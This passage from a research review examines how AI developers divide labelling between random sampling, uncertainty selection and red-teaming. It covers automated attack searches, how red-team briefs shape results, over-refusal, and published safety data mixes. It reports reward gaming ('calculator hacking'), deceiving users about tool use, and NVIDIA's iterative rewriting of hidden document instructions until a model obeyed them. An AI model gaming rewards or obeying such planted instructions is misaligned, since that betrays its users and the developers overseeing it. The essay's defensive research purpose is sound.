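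Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, then reweight its outputs. They warn that the copy may produce some kinds of failure far more readily than others. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and the altered copy fails in the first way half the time but in the second only once in 100,000 outputs. In about 99% of runs with 1,000 samples, the estimate is roughly half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single failure of the second kind gets a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but it nearly always makes the model look safer than it is.

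Their results are best for extremely rare events. They mostly used harmless events, such as the appearance of a particular word, because they could calculate the true probability independently. On a model with 120 million parameters, for words with a probability below one in ten million, ordinary sampling needed on average more than 800 times as much computing as their method. After training, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in 95% of repeats.

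The advantage can disappear for more common events. One test event, three given words in a given order, had a probability of about one in 10,000. The method needed only 256 samples to estimate it instead of 29,000, but it used more than twice as much computing as drawing the 29,000 samples once training the altered copy was counted. Training a copy for a single-word event took 38,400 outputs, and the method checked each one for the word. That is easy for a program, but a doctor could not check doses in that many outputs. If the training signal does not register an important kind of failure, the reweighting cannot recover it.

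Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given harmful behaviour. They then use the growth of the largest probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries.

### Training on the failures

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on failures could remove them, using injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued short stories, and a second model, the filter, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The filter failed when it let such a continuation through.

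Searching for failures greatly increased the share of labeled examples that were injurious. The share was 2.4% in a large test set of ordinary stories, 46% in training examples that contractors wrote to fool the filter, and 62% in those they wrote with a tool that suggested changes to the text. Automatic paraphrases of earlier examples were easier to produce, but only 21% of them were injurious.

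Ziegler and colleagues kept the number of training labels at 166,210 and replaced about 11% of the ordinary stories with examples from the search. Contractors then took about twice as long to fool the filter, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. Moving those labels from random examples to search did not measurably worsen the filter's performance on ordinary stories.

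However, the ordinary test also could not show that the filter had become harder to fool. Among 100,033 stories, each labelled at least twice, 2,447 contained an injury. The filter missed two of them before training on the search examples and two afterwards.

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, automate the search and try to cover more types of failure. Earlier automated methods tended to find variations of the same prompt, and one repeatedly produced prompts about locating someone's home. In *Active Attacks*, an attacking model searches for prompts that produce harmful answers, and after each round the researchers train the target model to refuse the prompts found so far. The attacker then starts over and has to look for other weaknesses.

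The variety of harm categories rose over about the first five rounds and then levelled off. Yun and colleagues trained four small open-weight models on 1,024 prompts from each search method and tested them on prompts from all the methods. The models avoided a harmful answer 99.7% of the time after training on the new method's prompts, 91.0% after training on those of the next best method, and 39.6% with no such training. The extra rounds added only 6% to the training time.

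The search may have missed some types of failure despite the levelling-off. In the main experiments, a single safety classifier rewarded the attacker, defined the harm categories and judged the final answers. Any harm the classifier did not detect would have been missing from both the search and the test. The classifier could easily miss a wrong dose in a polite and helpful answer, for example.

### Examples of bad behaviour for reward models

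Reward models may need failures in their data even when nobody is attacking the system. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue this for robots, whose training data consist mostly of successful attempts. They compared the scores of three reward models with human rankings of real robot videos. On simple tasks, such as picking up and placing an object, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. On tool-use tasks, they agreed with people on 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

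The models often rewarded visible progress and overlooked damage. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores.

Tian and colleagues then showed one of the models examples of failure, without retraining it. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. The experiment measured agreement with human rankings, so it doesn't show whether robots trained with the improved scores would behave better. Harmful text is much easier to collect than videos of robot accidents, so the shortage of failure examples may be less severe for language models.

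Some researchers would prefer to improve the reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty instead of collecting failures. Tian and colleagues reply that a reward model's false positives are bad behaviours that it scores highly, and that data without bad behaviours offer almost no way to check for them. Their reply also applies to selection rules such as information gain and value of information. When all the reward models share a mistake, these rules give the developer no outside reason to doubt them, but a failure found by a search can.

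### How the brief changes the findings

Red-teamers find failures mainly where they are told to look. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from one open-ended line to several hundred words of rules and definitions. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions that named different harms at different levels of detail. An AI tester used each version to attack five open-weight models, and another AI model judged the 20,812 valid results. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

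| Harm named in the brief | General area | Narrower type | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical harm | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Psychological harm | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |

At these rates, 1,000 labels would yield between 125 and 227 failures with the same tester and target models. More detailed briefs produced fewer failures for physical harm and harm to autonomy. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals in well-guarded models, while a narrow brief on autonomy limits the search. The harm area changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the target model did (1.31).

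Briefs with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Briefs that defined the harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those that did not. These two comparisons are weaker evidence because they are between different briefs among the original five, which also differed in other ways. The main patterns recurred when a frontier model did the testing or served as the target. The study used no human testers, who might respond differently to the same instructions.

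Feffer and colleagues count mild and severe harms alike, so a higher success rate does not necessarily mean a better search. A developer who chose the instructions with the highest success rate in this study would concentrate on psychological harm and find fewer physical dangers. They conclude that a low success rate can reflect the instructions as well as the model, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions don't cover.

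Testers' habits can also narrow a search. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, contractors tended to submit borderline or ambiguous injuries as the story filter improved. The researchers used the same tool with different strategies and found more blatant ones. This weakens the study's finding that the remaining failures were milder after training, because the contractors may have missed the worse ones. Red-teaming can therefore drift towards close calls, much as some selection rules do. If a developer counts every successful attempt equally, testers have little reason to spend an hour finding one severe failure when they could find two borderline ones in the same time.

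### Refusing harmless requests

A system that refused everything would pass any test that counts only harmful answers. Yun and colleagues reported a 99.7% success rate for their trained model and found little change on six tests of general ability. But none of these results shows whether the model refuses harmless requests, which would be an important drawback.

The story filter rejected 25.5% of harmless continuations before training on the search examples and 24.5% after, so the added failures did not increase these rejections. The rejections came from the strict cut-off that Ziegler and colleagues chose in order to miss almost no injuries. People rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones, because the language model could write another continuation whenever the filter rejected one.

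An assistant often has no such alternative. A parent who asks for the correct dose of a painkiller needs the answer, and could make a worse guess if the assistant refuses. At the filter's rate, an assistant would refuse about 245,000 of every million harmless requests. A developer can detect and limit these refusals by using part of the red-teaming budget for harmless prompts that resemble the dangerous ones, and by labeling unnecessary refusals as failures too.

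### Common in the search, rare in use

Prompts that once caused failures can also be a poor guide to how the next model will behave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such prompts with representative traffic at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next answer. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed content or deceiving the user about tool use.

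They compared the forecasts with what happened after release for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half. For disallowed content, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's set of prompts that had caused earlier failures did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer who trained against those prompts and saw fewer failures on them would have learned little about whether users were seeing fewer.

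Representative traffic can also reveal failures that nobody has thought to search for. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that auditing simulated conversations before GPT-5.1's release would have exposed "calculator hacking", a new way of gaming the reward that appeared in that model. But they later forecast its rate in GPT-5.4 at 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation's rate forecasts were on average no better than assuming the rates would not change.

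Any estimated rate also depends on which prompts the developer assumes are typical. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a search for prompts that make a model consume extreme amounts of resources. Across twelve models, the estimated probability of this behaviour varied substantially with the model and the assumed mix of prompts.

Like random labelling, sampling representative traffic can miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues estimate that the lowest rate at which they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour is about three in 100,000, and they still consider stress tests crucial for rarer dangers. A failure's frequency in past traffic may also greatly understate the harm it will do when someone wants the harmful answer, because a person who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and share it with others.

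## Developers' records of how labels were divided

A developer can divide the labelling budget between several ways of choosing what to label, instead of ranking everything by one score. Some developers have published how they did this, though few give all the numbers.

### OpenAI's moderation labels

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained a model to detect text such as threats or encouragement of self-harm. Annotators sorted texts into categories rather than comparing them. Serious cases were rare in a sample of user prompts, where 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

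In each round, OpenAI drew a large random sample of real traffic, scored it with the latest version of the model, and picked texts for labelling in three parallel ways:

- at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic;
- at random from the texts that scored above a threshold in some category, which were probably undesired;
- by uncertainty, taking the texts with scores closest to 50%.

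OpenAI then reweighted the combined selection to make it more varied. It changed the mixture over time to suit the traffic and the categories it most wanted to improve, but did not publish its proportions.

Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with purely random selection. Each method ran for three rounds and chose about 2,000 texts per round from 500,000. The table shows how often the chosen texts belonged to some of the rarer categories.

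| Category | Random selection | OpenAI's mixture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Any undesired category | 3.4% | about 40% | about 12 |

At these rates, 2,000 random labels would contain fewer than one hateful threat on average, compared with about 13 in 2,000 labels from the mixture. The model trained on the mixture also improved more in every category. But the experiment tested the mixture as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the uncertain texts contributed.

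A score of 50% also means something different for a single text than for a comparison. Self-harm appeared in 0.09% of random texts, so a text accurately scored at 50% is about 550 times as likely as a random one to involve it. Choosing uncertain texts therefore selects for dangerous ones. In a comparison, however, a 50% prediction may only mean that the two answers are equally good.

In *TAR on Social Media*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) found the same effect in simulations on two public moderation datasets. For a category covering 13% of Wikipedia comments, labelling the most uncertain comments worked better than labelling the highest-scoring ones, because the highest-scoring ones were too alike. For categories covering 0.2% to 1.7% of texts, the two methods behaved similarly, because even the highest-scoring texts were uncertain cases. Every simulation started with one known example of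 the category, which someone would have to find first in practice.

OpenAI's guided selection could also miss dangerous texts. One that the model scored near zero could be selected for labeling only through the random part, where self-harm would turn up about once in 1,000 labels. OpenAI therefore had GPT-3 write examples for categories that were still short of them after several rounds, and its staff red-teamed each new model before release. They found, for instance, that one version gave high hate scores to texts containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets.

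### Separate collections at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta divided their human comparisons by purpose. Anthropic collected helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons separately for its public dataset in 2022. Workers steered the conversations in both collections, so they, rather than a selection rule, decided which prompts to explore.

The two collections began at almost the same size, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for red-teaming. Later rounds, which used improved models, added about 74,000 comparisons for helpfulness and only about 2,000 for red-teaming, so the red-teaming share of the total fell from 49% to 27%. A separate red-teaming collection therefore guarantees attention to failures only while the developer keeps funding it.

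Meta also collected safety and helpfulness comparisons separately for Llama 2 in 2023, and asked the safety annotators to write adversarial prompts. It reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons in total but not how many were about safety. It did report the training mix for its safety reward model, which was roughly 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. Meta included the helpfulness data because it made the model more accurate on pairs in which both answers were safe.

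### Safety shares in open preference data

The most detailed recent figures come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists 425,145 prompts for preference training, of which 63,695 (15.0%) concern safety or requests that a model should decline for other reasons. Two of the safety sources and one mathematics source contribute 26,356 prompts each, which suggests that the institute set a fixed quota per source rather than scoring each prompt.

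*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that safety makes up 26,671 of 259,922 preference prompts (10.3%) for the Instruct models, which answer directly, and 11,881 of 200,000 (5.9%) for the Think models, which reason at length first. The table compares these shares with each model's average safety score before and after preference training, where higher is better.

| Model | Safety share of preference prompts | Safety score before | Safety score after |
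|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 15.0% | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 15.0% | 94.4 | 89.0 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 10.3% | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 10.3% | 92.1 | 88.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 5.9% | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 5.9% | 64.8 | 65.3 |

Safety scores fell most for the models with the largest share of safety prompts, but this doesn't show that the safety data did harm. The Tülu models' scores started high and so had further to fall, and the datasets also differed in their other prompts, answers and labels. The 15.0% is a share of all the prompts listed for both Tülu models, and neither model used every one. The figures don't include versions of the models trained on the same data minus the safety prompts, so it is unclear whether scores would have fallen further without those prompts.

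The Olmo 3 team did test individual kinds of data at an earlier stage of training, when the model learns to imitate example answers. Adding safety examples to a basic mixture for the Instruct model lowered its average on eight ability benchmarks, none of which measured safety, from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of any addition. The team still put 110,295 safety examples into the final data for that stage, about 5% of the total, so it cannot have chosen the data by that average alone.

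For preference training, the team started from a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts and tested the effect of removing or adding each kind of prompt. The effects were hard to predict, and adding coding prompts even lowered coding scores. The team then wrote nine candidate mixtures by hand and kept the one that performed best. Safety prompts had their own sources, but the team doesn't describe a minimum share for them that would hold regardless of the test results.

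These shares are also a poor measure of human attention, because AI judges or fixed rules supplied most of the labels. A large safety share therefore took the developer little more effort than a small one.

### How developers chose the pairs

For the Think models, the Olmo 3 team followed Geng and colleagues in always labelling the larger model's answer as the preferred one. The two models were Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. No judge compared their answers, even for the 11,881 prompts set aside for safety, so the labels on those prompts are not judgements about safety. If the larger model complied with a harmful request and the smaller one refused, the label would favour the harmful answer.

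For the Instruct models, the team also used an AI judge. At first it collected answers mostly from strong models, and the resulting data worked no better than its older dataset. The team suspected that both answers in a pair were usually too good to differ much. It tested several changes on a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 51.9 on nine ability benchmarks before preference training:

| Preference data | Average score |
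|---|---|
| Older dataset (OLMo 2) | 55.5 |
| New judged pairs, mostly from strong models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Large model preferred to small model | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and large-over-small pairs together | 60.4 |

The team therefore deliberately moved away from near-ties, which predictive entropy would select. Again, none of the nine benchmarks covered safety, so the experiment can't show whether the wider contrasts helped with serious failures.

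The large-over-small method may also work less well elsewhere. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested two small models that had already learned to follow instructions. Training on pairs from the same two sizes of Qwen model raised the small models' average scores by only 0.17 and 0.32 percentage points. Training on a preference dataset made for a small OLMo 2 model raised them by 3.18 and 3.83 points.

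For its recent models, NVIDIA uses simple patterns to choose which answers to compare during reinforcement learning. The judge is a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the system writes 16 answers to each prompt and arranges them in a ring. The judge compares each answer only with the next one, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same prompts but compares every pair to get a better training signal. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the judge compares every answer with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. None of these patterns depends on how close a pair's scores are predicted to be.

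Informativeness does affect which prompts these developers use when a program or an AI judge can score each answer. The Olmo 3 team had its 7-billion-parameter Think model attempt each reinforcement-learning prompt eight times and removed the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. NVIDIA removed the tasks that Nemotron 3 Nano always solved. It then fixed each subject's share of every batch, so that a difficult subject could not displace the others, and moved from easier to harder tasks within each subject.

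Filters like these save computing time on mathematics and code, but they would be risky where failures are rare. If a model fails on a prompt once in a hundred attempts, the Olmo 3 filter would keep that prompt less than once in 10,000 times, however serious the failure. The filter did not affect safety prompts because the reinforcement-learning data had no safety category.

### Safety data made for the purpose

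Several developers use a separate method to build their safety data. NVIDIA trained the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano on human preferences and a separate set of artificial safety pairs. Each pair matched a safe answer with either an unsafe answer or a needless refusal, so the judge could learn to avoid both mistakes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also lists its safety data separately, as 16,080 pairs from two sources. The larger source appears, from its name, to be a reworked version of Anthropic's 2022 data.

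*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a specialised model for resisting instructions hidden in documents, such as a support ticket that tells an AI agent to change a record. To create the training data, one model rewrote each hidden instruction until another model obeyed it, and NVIDIA kept only the successful attacks. A program then checked whether the model in training carried out the forbidden action. This red-teaming had its own data and measure of success, so these cases did not compete with ordinary chat for labels. The method can find only attacks that work on the model chosen as the target, and it covers four types of harm that NVIDIA named in advance.

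*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the video company Bilibili made preference pairs for its small Index models. For writing prompts, a reward model scored answers to form the pairs. For following instructions, people built and labelled the pairs. For safety, the team first used pairs that ranked refusals written by people above the model's own answers, but the model then refused too often and lost other abilities. Using refusals written by the model instead avoided both problems. The way a developer makes safety pairs can therefore matter, as well as the number it makes.

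### What the records leave out

Li and colleagues report more than 100,000 pairs in total but don't say how many concern safety. NVIDIA reports that in the first stage of the final training of Nemotron 3.5 Super, 35% of prompts went to a specialised model for agent tasks, 25% to one for reasoning, 20% to one for human preferences and 15% to one for using tools on images. It describes the preference data behind the 20% only as similar to the data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with some additions, so a reader cannot work out how many of those comparisons concerned safety or whether NVIDIA used a selection rule to choose any of them.

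No developer discussed here reports using a single informativeness score to assign all its labels. This is weak evidence about the industry, because developers choose what to publish and the fullest figures come from open models. It is also hard to tell from the published shares what made a model safer. When the Olmo 3 team extended reinforcement learning for its 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps, the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, the largest gain of any stage with reported safety scores. The data for that stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.
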